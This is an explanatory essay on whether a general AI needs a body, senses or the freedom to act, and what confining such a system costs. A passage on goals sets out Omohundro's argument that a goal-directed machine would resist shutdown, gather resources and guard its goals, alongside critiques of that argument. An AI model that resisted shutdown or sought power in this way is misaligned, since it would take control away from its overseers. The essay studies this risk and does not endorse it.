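# Whether a General AI Needs to Act, and What Confining It Costs

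## The question, and Turing's two routes to a thinking machine (1948–1950)

Artificial general intelligence usually means a machine that could match people at most kinds of mental work. Researchers disagree about whether such a machine would have to act. Some think it would need a body, or experiments of its own, or at least the freedom to carry out its plans. Others think it could leave all the acting to people. They often add that this would be safer, since many of the disasters they fear begin with a machine doing something that nobody approved.

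Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work in the 1930s laid the foundations of computer science, described both kinds of machine in a 1948 report called "Intelligent Machinery". He wrote that one way to build a thinking machine would be to take a whole man and replace him part by part with television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels, mechanical hands and some sort of electronic brain. The machine would have to "roam the countryside" to have a chance of finding things out for itself, and this would put ordinary citizens in serious danger. Even then it would have no experience of food, sex or sport. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but he rejected it as too slow and impractical.

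He proposed instead a brain more or less without a body, with organs of sight, speech and hearing at most. Turing listed five fields for such a machine to think about: games such as chess and poker, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Games and cryptography, and to a lesser extent translation and mathematics, appealed to him because they need little contact with the outside world. The later record of machines in all five fields shows that it was a good list. Learning a language would be the most impressive of the five, but he suspected that it depended too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible. That doubt looks much weaker now that language models (neural networks that engineers first train to predict the next piece of text) write fluently.

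In the same report, Turing made a distinction that bears on safety, between "controlling" and "active" machinery. Controlling machinery, such as a telephone, deals only with information, so its physical effects could be as small as anyone liked. Active machinery, such as a bulldozer, is meant to produce a definite physical effect. Turing thought the brain was controlling machinery. On this view, taking away the body would not remove any part that does the thinking.

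The distinction is less useful as a guide to danger, because a machine can move money or open doors just by sending information. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI systems, gives the example that a language model can describe an investment strategy, while a system with the right tools can place the trades. Turing would have had to classify both as controlling.

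### Helen Keller and the child machine

Two years later, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed a test that separates mind from body. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and tries to tell which is which. Turing wrote that this draws "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities, so the machine isn't penalised for its appearance. The test also made a thinking machine seem easier to build. Turing estimated the brain's storage at between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits and guessed that most of it stored visual impressions. He thought 10⁹ would be enough for the test, "at any rate against a blind man".

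To fill that storage, he suggested building something like a child's mind and then educating it. The child machine would have no legs and might have no eyes. Turing told his readers not to worry about this, because Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, had shown that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions "by some means or other".

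Turing did care how much information the channel between teacher and machine could carry. He argued that if a pupil receives only rewards and punishments, the amount of information it receives can't exceed the number of them. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows to learn it. The machine would therefore also need a language for receiving orders.

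Keller's case is weaker evidence than Turing suggested. As Chalmers (2024) points out in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, she kept touch, smell, taste and the bodily senses, and she was not deaf and blind from birth. She could also walk about and handle things. Her case shows that a mind can develop without two particular senses, but not that it can develop without any senses or without a body. At the end of the paper, Turing suggested that researchers could start with an abstract activity like chess, or buy the machine the best sense organs available and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which approach was right and thought researchers should try both.

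### What "acting" can mean

Even Turing's limbless machine acts in one sense, because it chooses what to compute next. Turing wrote that the orders it could obey would be rather intellectual, and that the important ones would determine the sequence in which it applied the rules of logic. At any point in an argument, a reasoner can validly take many different steps. The choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, even though neither commits a fallacy. It is hard to see how any thinker could do without making such choices.

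People who say that intelligence requires action usually mean something more, though not always the same thing. They may mean embodiment, which is having a body, real or simulated, through which a system senses and moves. They may mean intervention, which is setting a variable in the world oneself instead of only observing its value. A cook intervenes by turning up the heat to see what happens to the sauce. Or they may mean carrying out a plan step by step without waiting for permission.

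They may also mean having goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it ranks winning above losing. In their view, a language model that only reproduces the statistics of human writing is not goal-directed, but the further training that turns it into an assistant typically makes it so.

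A person or machine can have intelligence without the ability to act, or the ability to act without intelligence. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but almost wholly paralysed, can be very intelligent and want a great deal while having what Bengio and colleagues call "zero affordances", meaning no actions open to them. A motion-sensitive light switch, an example from Chai and Railton's *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), acts on the world with little or no thought. Chai, a computer scientist, and Railton, a philosopher, list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees, instead of ranking systems on a single scale of agency. The capacities are representing its surroundings and its options, directing effort at goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control.

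Definitions of an agent vary just as widely, and the loosest would include a thermostat. For questions of safety, it is more useful to define an agent narrowly, as a system that chooses actions over several steps to bring about outcomes, without a person approving each action. Autonomy is how much a system may do without such approval.

### What confinement can limit

Confinement is any deliberate limit on what a system can sense, output, affect or reason about. A developer can restrict its inputs, for instance by keeping it off the internet, or its outputs, perhaps by allowing only a number or a yes or no. The developer can also limit the system's effects by requiring a person to carry out its recommendations, and limit what it can reason about by having it represent only, say, positions on a chessboard.

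Developers can also restrict the training signal, the score that shapes the system while it learns. A model that learns to predict existing text is scored against text it cannot change. Reinforcement learning, which resembles Turing's rewards and punishments, makes behaviour more likely when its results score well, so it favours systems that are good at producing results.

Effects are the hardest of these to assess, because people act on what machines tell them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate systems from 0 to 5 on several scales, including autonomy and "efficacy", the power to change things that matter. A system that can only observe gets 0 for efficacy. One that influences the world through human intermediaries scores higher than one with comparable powers inside a simulation. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game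 Go, therefore gets 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy, while ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022 with no tools, gets 2 for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets 3 for each, and a Waymo driverless car gets 4 for each. The ratings are judgements and the two language models are old, but the comparison between AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 is sound, and it shows that a system that needs less supervision can easily have less influence.

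Four familiar kinds of software show how the senses of acting and the limits combine. None of the four has a body.

| | Intervenes to gather data | Chooses what to compute | Carries out plans | Has goals | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | No | Yes, by a fixed search rule | No, the driver does | A quick or short route | Subject matter, outputs, effects |
| Chess engine | Only inside the game | Yes | Only inside the game | Winning | Subject matter |
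| Chatbot without tools | Barely: it can ask the user questions | Yes | No, people act on its words | Some, from later training | Effects |
| Coding agent | Yes: it runs code and reads the errors | Yes | Yes | The user's task, and any that training has added | Permissions, walled-off computers |

The coding agent has no body, like the route planner, yet it scores high in every column that bears on control. Whether a machine has a body is therefore a poor guide to how much it can do unsupervised. The underlying model doesn't determine this either. According to *How are AI agents used?*, an agent's tools determine which actions it can take and its operators' configuration determines its autonomy, so the same model can run both the chatbot and the coding agent.

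### Strong and weak claims about the body

The thesis that thinking needs a body has a strong version, that all thought involves the body or bodily action, and a weak version, that some thought does. Chalmers finds the weak version much more plausible. Someone who had never had a body might not fully grasp what dancing is, or know how to ride a bicycle, but it is hard to say what a body contributes to the judgement that two plus two is four. He allows that arithmetic may require mental action, which is close to Turing's point about choosing the next step of a proof. The strong version would rule out a bodiless thinker, while the weak version implies only that such a thinker would be unable to have some kinds of thought.

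The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* repeatedly distinguishes between the body as a cause of thinking and the body as a part of it. The entry separates three ideas that are all called embodied cognition. One is that the kind of body an organism has limits the concepts it can acquire, so creatures with different bodies would understand their surroundings differently. Another is that scientists should stop describing minds in terms of symbols and inference. The third is that the body is literally a component of the thinking system. If the body is only a cause of thinking, something else, such as a very large library, might replace it in a machine, but nothing could if the body is a component of all thinking.

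Some writers use "weak" and "strong" differently. *4E Cognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, calls a mental process weakly embodied if it partly consists of brain activity typical of sensing and moving, and strongly embodied if it also includes parts of the body outside the brain. This distinction concerns where thinking happens and leaves open how much thinking needs a body.

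### Why goals are the worrying part

The standard argument that goal-directed machines are dangerous does not depend on malice or a body. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) made this argument in *AGI-08 Talk* using a robot whose only aim is to play chess. The robot cannot play chess when it is switched off, so any action that lets people switch it off scores very badly by its own measure. If it is good enough at choosing actions, it will choose ones that stop them. It also has reason to acquire more computers and energy, which would help it play more and better, and to prevent anyone from rewriting its goal. Writers on AI call these instrumental goals, meaning goals that a system pursues because they help with almost any other goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds information and keeping one's options open to the usual list.

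Existing chess engines do not resist being switched off, and Omohundro's argument does not imply that they would. It applies to systems powerful enough to model the effects of their own actions, and an engine that represents only the board cannot represent its off switch. Omohundro also defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking actions in the world. Anyone who accepts that definition has already assumed that intelligence requires action, and so will find the idea of a safe, inactive intelligence confused.

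In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) identifies a gap in the argument. He distinguishes three claims: that power would be useful for many goals, that many intelligent systems will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The third claim is much stronger than the other two. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things as well. He concludes that the leading arguments do not establish the strongest claim. That conclusion seems right, and the question then becomes what else a given machine has learned to value, which nobody can settle by reasoning about goals in general. A system could also do plenty of harm well short of catastrophe.

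Bengio and colleagues argue that losing control of an AI takes intelligence, goals and a range of possible actions together, so removing any one of the three would remove most of the risk. If they are right, developers could keep the intelligence and give up either the goals or the range of actions. There are four questions about what they would lose by doing so, and Turing had already touched on more than one of them when he judged his roaming machine sure, slow and dangerous.

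Can a machine that does not act think? The locked-in patient suggests that thought can survive the loss of action, but that patient had a lifetime of acting beforehand. Can such a machine learn as much as one that tests its guesses against the world? Chai and Railton call action a primary way of learning, and a machine without it might think well about the little it had learned. Can it compete once customers, companies and armies can buy a rival that does not wait for a person to approve each step? And would it be safe, given that people would still act on its answers?

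## Whether thought needs a body or senses (1963–2026)

A mind that can survive paralysis may still have needed action to develop. The best evidence comes from creatures that never acted much. In 1963 two American psychologists, Richard Held and Alan Hein, tried to produce such creatures by raising kittens in pairs.

### The kitten carousel

Held and Hein kept ten pairs of kittens in the dark and then put each pair into a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten wore a harness and could walk round the central post. The other sat in a gondola at the opposite end of the same bar, which carried it along an equivalent path. Both saw much the same striped walls, but only the walking kitten caused the changes it saw.

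The main test was a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath one half and far beneath the other. An animal that can see the difference in depth will step down on the side that looks shallow. The walking kittens did so in all twelve trials, while the carried kittens chose the deep side almost as often as the shallow one. The carried kittens also failed to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface. Held and Hein concluded that animals learn to guide their behaviour by sight only if they move themselves. But after two days of running free in a lit room, the carried kittens passed the same tests.

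In a 1970 follow-up, Hein and colleagues let each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while the apparatus carried it. The kitten later avoided the drop when it used the first eye but not when it used the other. This makes it hard to blame the failure on general timidity, since the same animal succeeded with its first eye. Inattention could still explain it, because a kitten may look more carefully while it is walking.

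Held found something similar in adults. Volunteers looked through a prism that shifted everything sideways and tried to mark the corners of a square. They learned to correct the error if they had watched their own hand while moving it, but not if an experimenter had moved the hand for them. In another experiment, people who walked about wearing prisms adapted, while people who steered themselves in a wheelchair did not. Held concluded that the feedback has to come from the movements that need correcting.

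Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. According to *Rediscovering Richard Held*, a 2020 review, several teams found no difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. The kitten experiment was particularly hard to replicate. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suspected that the carried kittens had just been bored. They tested kittens that couldn't walk, giving some of them toy racing cars to watch and letting others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow side, but kittens that had the same amount of light and nothing to hold their attention did not.

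By the 1970s most researchers in the field thought that self-produced movement helped but was not essential. The psychologist Irving Rock said that movement matters only because it lets the perceiver register certain information. Some later evidence supports Held, since people can see the same ambiguous visual motion differently depending on whether they moved their own heads or someone else moved them. *Rediscovering Richard Held* defends the stronger view that perceptual learning consists partly of activity, but it counts shifting one's attention as activity, and even a paralysed patient learning to operate a computer by brain signals. A definition that wide would also cover a motionless machine that chose what to look at, so it gives little support to the view that intelligence needs limbs.

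### Know-how, robots and symbols

Held was writing about eyes and hands, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a broader claim in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The book criticized the AI programs of the time, which applied explicit rules to explicit facts. Dreyfus thought that most human competence doesn't work this way. An experienced driver changes gear without consulting a rule, and a guest at a party usually knows how close to stand to a stranger without being able to say how. If a programmer tried to write this know-how down as rules, each rule would need another rule for when it applied, and so on without end. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing already make some things stand out as relevant.

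The best reply is to accept that nobody can write the rules down and let a machine learn the skill from examples. A neural network does this by adjusting the strengths of its connections, so no programmer has to state what it has learned. In a new introduction in 1992, Dreyfus granted much of this but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared their needs and had a humanlike body. Language models have weakened that position. Chalmers notes that engineers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt models trained on text to control a body, with brief further training. He suggests this may be because a very large amount of text already contains much of the background that Dreyfus had in mind. Dreyfus was right about rules, which was important in 1972, but his argument that only a body can supply a sense of what is relevant was always less secure.

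Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar conclusion by building robots. Those he made from the mid-1980s had no central planner or central model of their surroundings. He stacked simple layers of control, each linking sensors directly to motors. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and another sent it towards places it could see in the distance. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, so a robot that can look again doesn't need to keep a description. One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from the laboratory's offices. Brooks pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce insects than to get from apes to mathematicians, and inferred that perceiving and moving were the hard part and that reasoning would be fairly easy to add later.

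The cognitive scientist David Kirsh answered Brooks in a 1991 paper, *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* Looking again works when everything the robot needs to know is in front of it, but it doesn't help the robot plan next week's journey or work out what would have happened if the bridge had been closed. Much of human thought is about absent things like these. Brooks was also wrong about the order in which AI would develop, since chess and Go programs reached expert level without first having an insect's abilities. He may still have been right that moving about in a cluttered room is harder than playing chess, but it would not follow that a chess player needs to be able to cross the room.

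The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad put the objection in terms of meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each character would lead only to other unknown characters, and the search would never end. He thought a computer that only shuffles symbols was in the same position. He proposed tying a basic set of symbols to categories that the system could pick out with its senses, and building the rest from those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence, without having seen one. In this debate, "grounding" means whatever connects symbols to the things they stand for.

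Harnad's dictionary argument shows that definitions can't be the whole source of meaning, but not that every thinker needs senses of its own. People use plenty of words for things they have never encountered, and they can do so because someone else has encountered them. Chalmers argues that a community of speakers can provide the same connection for a machine, since the word "water" got into the text because of water. A large body of text also contains more than a dictionary, because it records what people said about particular events as well as how they defined their terms. Whether that is enough is partly an empirical question, which researchers have tried to answer by testing language models.

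### Children who can hardly move

If the strongest version of Dreyfus's or Brooks's view were right, people who had never been able to move much should have trouble thinking. Spinal muscular atrophy is close to a test of this. It is a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles but leaves the senses intact. Untreated children with type 1, the severe form that begins in the first six months of life, never sit up unaided. Many can't speak intelligibly, and until recently most died very young.

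Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, examined the records of 22 untreated children with type 1, aged 3 to 11, at a clinic in Milan. The children had taken Raven's matrices, a test that involves choosing the missing piece of a pattern from six options. Children normally point to their answer, but here the examiner pointed to each option in turn and the child signalled yes or no however they could, such as by moving their eyebrows. The median IQ was 120, with a range of 100 to 130. Thirteen of the children also completed a grammar test, in which they chose pictures to match spoken sentences, and their median was at the 50th percentile for their age.

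The severity of the children's paralysis was almost uncorrelated with their IQ (0.02), whereas their motor ability was strongly correlated with the quality of their speech (0.83). The two oldest children, aged 10 and 11, had no functional speech and scored 3 and 4 out of 64 on a movement scale, but each had an IQ of 110.

These figures probably overstate the ability of the group as a whole. The clinic had seen 74 children with type 1, and Zappa and colleagues could only include those who could reliably signal yes and no. They also left out children with epilepsy, low blood oxygen or respiratory failure, among other conditions. A child whose mind had failed to develop would have been unlikely to get into the sample. There was no control group, and an examiner who points to the answers one by one could give unintended hints. But selection can't explain everything, because if abstract reasoning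 required extensive movement, there should have been no children with type 1 who were capable of it.

Other methods have given less encouraging results. Polido, Miranda and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, reviewed nine studies covering various types of the disease. Performance was normal in three studies, above average in some respects in three, and below average in the other three. Poor results were more common where the sample included type 1. In one of those studies, 12 children with type 1 and 12 healthy children matched pairs of items by looking at them for two seconds while a camera tracked their eyes. The groups did equally well at matching identical pictures, but the children with the disease were slower and less accurate at matching pictures to colours, capital letters to small ones, and numerals to number words. Some of these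 tasks depend on schooling, and some of the children may have done badly because the equipment was new to them.

*Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two severe cases in China, a girl of six and a boy of eight, both with IQs of 40 or below. Tests that ask paralysed children to speak or use their hands do not entirely explain this impairment, because the boy also could not recognise familiar objects or remember daily routines. Both children had abnormal brain scans, with slightly enlarged fluid spaces in both and white matter changes in the boy. The paper also cites a German study of 20 treated children with type 1, of whom 55% had cognitive deficits.

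The scans point to the most awkward confound in this research, which is that the missing protein may matter in the brain as well as in the spinal cord. The disease could then cause paralysis and slow thinking separately, so a low score from a paralysed child would be weak evidence about the effects of paralysis. A high score is more informative, because the child achieved it despite both the disease and the lack of movement.

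Drugs that became available from 2016 have let many more of these children survive and move. In *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026) assessed 32 treated children with type 1, aged 18 to 30 months, on a standard test of infant development with an average score of 100. Their median score was 85 for cognition and 80 for language, and 14 of the 32 scored below 85 for cognition.

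The treated children's results can't be compared directly with those of the untreated children in the earlier Milan study. The treated children were much younger and took a different test, and the untreated children had all survived to at least the age of three with a disease that used to kill most infants who had it. Among the treated children, hand skill correlated with cognitive scores (0.65) and language scores (0.75), and still did after Biagi and colleagues allowed for general motor function, which had no significant link to cognition. They suggest that handling objects may contribute to a child's early thinking, and that hand skill and thought may share brain circuits. They also acknowledge that some items in the cognitive test require the child to reach for or manipulate something. Because each child was assessed only once, nobody can tell these explanations apart.

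*Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy*, a review of 23 studies, concludes that general intelligence is mostly preserved, especially in the milder types, while outcomes in the early-onset form range from global delay to near-normal. The most disabled patients are difficult to test at any age. *Exploratory evaluation of an eye-tracking system in patients* tested seven bedridden participants, six of them on ventilators. All seven could attempt the easiest matching test by gaze, but only five could do the harder levels. Such tests provide no evidence about the thinking of patients who cannot respond.

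All of these children were active in the sense that matters for a sealed machine, because they asked for things and got replies, if only by signalling yes or no to a parent who guessed well. Fifteen of the 22 untreated children in Milan also drove powered wheelchairs, some with a small joystick. Their cases are good evidence that reasoning does not need a lifetime of walking and grasping, but they provide no evidence about a mind that could only watch.

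### Late crawlers and the sense of space

If movement matters to any kind of thinking, it should matter to understanding space. Babies of eight or nine months who have found a toy several times in one hiding place often keep searching there, even after watching someone hide it in another. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with infants who were all eight and a half months old. After a three-second delay, 76% of those with at least nine weeks' experience of crawling on hands and knees or using a wheeled walker searched in the right place, compared with 13% of those who could not yet move around. Infants who crawled on their bellies did no better than those who could not move around, perhaps because the effort took all their attention.

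Two findings make it less likely that babies who crawl early do better on the hiding test just because they are more advanced in general. Infants in Beijing who began to crawl two to four months later than American norms did badly on the test until they crawled, then improved quickly, whatever their age. Seven infants with spina bifida, a defect of the developing spine that delays crawling, searched correctly 14% of the time before they could crawl and 64% afterwards. Even so, Anderson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown that crawling causes the improvement.

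The causal evidence is better for fear of heights. Experimenters took babies who couldn't crawl and randomly assigned some of them to practise driving a small powered cart with a joystick. Those babies came to rely more on their peripheral vision to keep their balance, and their hearts raced more than the other babies' did when an experimenter lowered them over the deep side of a visual cliff. But human infants can see depth months before they are wary of it. At six months, they already stretch out their arms when lowered towards the shallow side of the cliff but not the deep side. Any of Held and Hein's kittens that stepped calmly over the edge may therefore still have seen the drop.

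Another disability helps show how necessary crawling is: children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy can usually sit and use their hands, but they can't crawl or walk. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reports three experiments with such children, aged about two to three, who had never driven a powered wheelchair either. Twelve of them did as well as healthy children at finding an object under one of several cups after an experimenter turned the tray 180 degrees. In a harder search task, 14 of them did better than healthy children. Another 12 understood words for spatial relations as well as their peers and were better at producing them, especially "in front of" and "behind".

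Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière offer two explanations. The children may pay closer attention to their surroundings, or they may learn about space by getting adults to move things for them, which takes precise language. Both fit an older experiment that Anderson and colleagues recount, in which children aged four to six had to find objects placed around a large room. Beforehand, some had walked round it by themselves, some had walked where an adult led them, and some had ridden in a wheelchair. Those who had chosen the route, either by walking independently or by telling the person pushing the wheelchair where to go, later did better than the others, including those who had been led on foot.

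This result differs from Held's, in which adults who steered a wheelchair while wearing prisms did not adapt to them. The two results are compatible if some skills, such as correcting one's aim, depend on particular muscles, while others, such as knowing where the toys are, depend only on deciding what to look at next. Most of what people want from a general AI seems closer to the second kind of skill.

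### Can text alone carry meaning?

Early language models learned only from text. They shifted the argument from whether thought needs a body to whether a system could learn meaning from words alone. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that it could not, even in principle.

They defined form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between those marks and what a speaker intends to communicate by them. That intention is nearly always about something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants opened. A system trained only on form gets the marks without the intentions, so it has nothing from which to learn the relation between them.

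Their illustration was a very clever octopus. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of their conversation, then cuts the line and answers in place of one of them. It does well with small talk. If its correspondent says she has built a coconut catapult, it can reply with vague praise. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help. In the paper's words, quoted by Chalmers, such a system would "lack[...] the ability to connect its utterances to the world".

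Bender and Koller gave the request about the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got rambling nonsense. Later models give sensible advice about bears. This counts against the prediction, although Bender and Koller could answer that the newer models have just read more. The octopus had access only to the chatter of two people, whereas a modern model has read many accounts of animals, weapons and emergencies. But if a system can answer any question anyone invents about bears and sticks, the test can no longer show that it lacks understanding, and the argument has to rest on the definition alone.

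The definition is also open to dispute. People's intentions and the world they write about both leave traces in their text. The order of the words in a million cooking recipes depends partly on how eggs behave. Whether a learner could infer the causes from these traces depends on how much information they contain, which is hard to settle in advance. The argument also covers fewer systems than it used to, because it was about training on form alone. The leading models now learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers, and many use software tools.

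### What a pure thinker could think

Chalmers challenges the assumption behind all these objections, that thought requires senses. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything and does not even have mental images. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna had already imagined a man created in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he could not feel them, and held that this man would still know that he existed. Chalmers starts with arithmetic. It seems easy to conceive of a system that judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. He holds that what we can conceive of in this way is possible unless something defeats the inference, and he examines what might defeat it.

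One possibility Chalmers considers is that thinking might have a hidden essence, as water turned out to be H₂O, and that this essence might involve sensing. A machine without senses that seemed to think would then be doing something else, which he calls "schminking". He sees no good candidate for such an essence in current science, and he argues that a machine that schminked would in many ways be on a par with a person who thought.

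Another candidate is the theory that all concepts consist partly of sensory representations. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Chalmers thinks the psychological evidence favours a mixture, in which abstract subjects such as mathematics rely on representations that belong to no particular sense. Lawrence Barsalou, a leading defender of the sensory theory for humans, accepts that an AI system might have non-sensory concepts.

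Philosophers have also argued that what people think depends on their surroundings. In Hilary Putnam's well-known example, a person's thoughts about water are about H₂O because that is what the person's community has dealt with. Chalmers accepts this for water but not for "two" or "plus". He sees a similar limit to the thesis, which he helped make famous, that notebooks and other tools can be part of a person's mind, since the usual argument for it assumes that some thinking happens without tools. He thinks the strong thesis about the body and a similar one about motor action fail in the same way.

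The step from what we can conceive to what is possible is the most disputable part of the argument. Someone who believes that thought is essentially biological will say that Chalmers has imagined only "schminking", something that resembles thought. That would still be enough for an engineer. A more serious limitation is that the argument doesn't explain how a pure thinker might come into being. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human born without any working senses would never develop the ability to think. His pure thinker starts with its concepts already in place, unlike a machine that has to learn them from something.

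A pure thinker could not fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful". It would understand walking and singing only in theory, and it could treat space as a mathematical structure without knowing what it is like to see across a room. It couldn't think "that one" about an object in front of it. It probably couldn't think about Barack Obama either, because nothing would connect it to him. It would still have the concepts of logic, mathematics, cause, truth and itself. It could also speculate that the world contains certain quantities related by certain laws, but its picture of everything outside its own mind would be almost entirely structural.

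Language can supply much of what a system without senses lacks. Chalmers describes a "pure thinker/talker" that has no senses apart from receiving and producing words. Once people have told it enough about Obama, it can think about him, just as most people can think about Julius Caesar because they have heard or read about him. But language cannot supply the experience of red. Philosophers often make this point with Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary can answer almost any question about red. She learns something when she first sees a tomato, but it isn't obvious that she can now answer questions she couldn't answer before.

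Chalmers says he has not shown that language models think. There may be other reasons why they don't, to do with consciousness or biology, for example. He claims only that a lack of senses is not one of those reasons, and his case for that is strong.

### What language models learn about colour and movement

If a model trained on text is like Mary, it should represent how colours relate to one another without having seen any. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested this in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* They compared the distances between language models' internal representations of colour words with distances in a standard colour space, which is designed so that distances match the differences people see. The two arrangements corresponded to a significant degree. The match was better for warm colours than for cool ones, which may be related to how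 people talk about them.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick went further in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They gave text-only models a few examples that linked words to a simple world written in symbols, such as a grid with an object on the left, and then asked about directions the examples had not covered. Small models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 could often work out "right" after being shown "left", and it did something similar with colours. The model seems to have already represented how these concepts relate to each other, and to have needed only a few examples to apply that structure to the grid. This is close to Harnad's remedy, but with far fewer grounded symbols than one might have expected and most of the structure learned from text.

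Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts*, compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from models. Some scales had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word is. Others measured how much people experience the thing through sight, smell and the other senses, or act on it with the hands, mouth, legs and so on. The models resembled people most on the non-sensory scales, less on the sensory ones and least on the scales for bodily action. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on the scales related to vision.

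The moderate version of the embodiment thesis predicts this pattern. The pattern could also arise because people rarely write down which muscles they use, in which case better text might close some of the gap. Ratings are also an indirect measure, since a model could misjudge how much a person uses the torso in connection with a word and still describe the action accurately.

These results all come from old models. Abdou and colleagues used small systems that predate ChatGPT, Patel and Pavlick tested nothing later than GPT-3, and Xu and colleagues tested models of GPT-4's generation. The results therefore don't show how well current systems understand colour or movement. They are useful now because they show what a model can learn from text alone, which is harder to study in newer models because most of them have also learned from images.

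OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without image input on a range of examinations, and Chalmers notes that the two versions usually scored the same or nearly so. He predicts that sensory input should not improve a powerful model's performance on text tasks at all, provided that both versions receive the same information in some form. In practice they would not, because images contain many facts that nobody has described, and a text-only model would miss them.

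### The version of the claim that survives

Very little now supports the claim that all thought needs a body. Children who can barely move an eyebrow can reason about patterns at least as well as their peers, and the philosophical arguments for the claim mostly establish only a weaker version of it. The claim that a thinker needs its own senses is only slightly better supported, since words can convey a surprising amount of what other people have sensed.

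There is a good case for the more modest claim that some concepts, especially those of colour, pain and bodily skill, are incomplete in anyone who has not had the relevant experience. A machine without a body would probably have the same gaps, which would matter if it had to teach dancing or judge how much something hurts, but much less if it had to prove theorems or draft contracts.

The debate tends to hide the fact that in nearly every case where a learner did well without moving, someone else moved on the learner's behalf. Parents fetched things for the paralysed children, an adult pushed the wheelchair, and millions of people with bodies wrote the text from which the models learned about colour. A machine can use that experience only where someone has recorded it. Questions that nobody has yet looked into are harder, because answering them may take an experiment.

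## What a learner gains by intervening in the world (1990s–2025)

A learner that can experiment has two advantages over one that can only read or watch. It can choose which facts to collect, and it can find out what causes what. Since the 1990s, computer scientists and statisticians have worked out how much these advantages help in simple cases. Both can help a great deal, but a learner can often get the same benefit when someone else runs the experiments.

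### Choosing which examples to learn from

Much of machine learning consists of learning to sort things into classes from labelled examples, such as photographs that a person has marked "cat" or "dog". Labelling takes a lot of work. ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million labelled photographs, took 48,940 workers in 167 countries more than two years, as Zhu recounts in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023). A passive learner uses whatever labelled examples it is given, while an active learner chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label.

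Suppose a clinic calls a test result "high" when it exceeds some cut-off between 0 and 1, and a learner has to find the cut-off to within 0.001. If the learner receives random results labelled "normal" or "high", it can only place the cut-off between the largest "normal" result and the smallest "high" one. That gap is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 labels. An active learner chooses which results the clinic labels. It starts with 0.5, tries 0.25 next if 0.5 is "high", and keeps halving the range. Ten halvings shrink the range by a factor of 1,024, so about 10 labels are enough.

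Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* gives the general rule for this kind of problem. If ε is the error the learner will tolerate, it needs on the order of 1/ε labels when examples are random and log(1/ε) when it chooses them. For an error of one in a million, that is about a million random labels or 20 chosen ones. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and only if the learner had no idea what the answer would be, which is close to Turing's point about rewards and punishments. Most random examples fall well away from the cut-off, where the learner could have predicted the answer, so their labels add little information.

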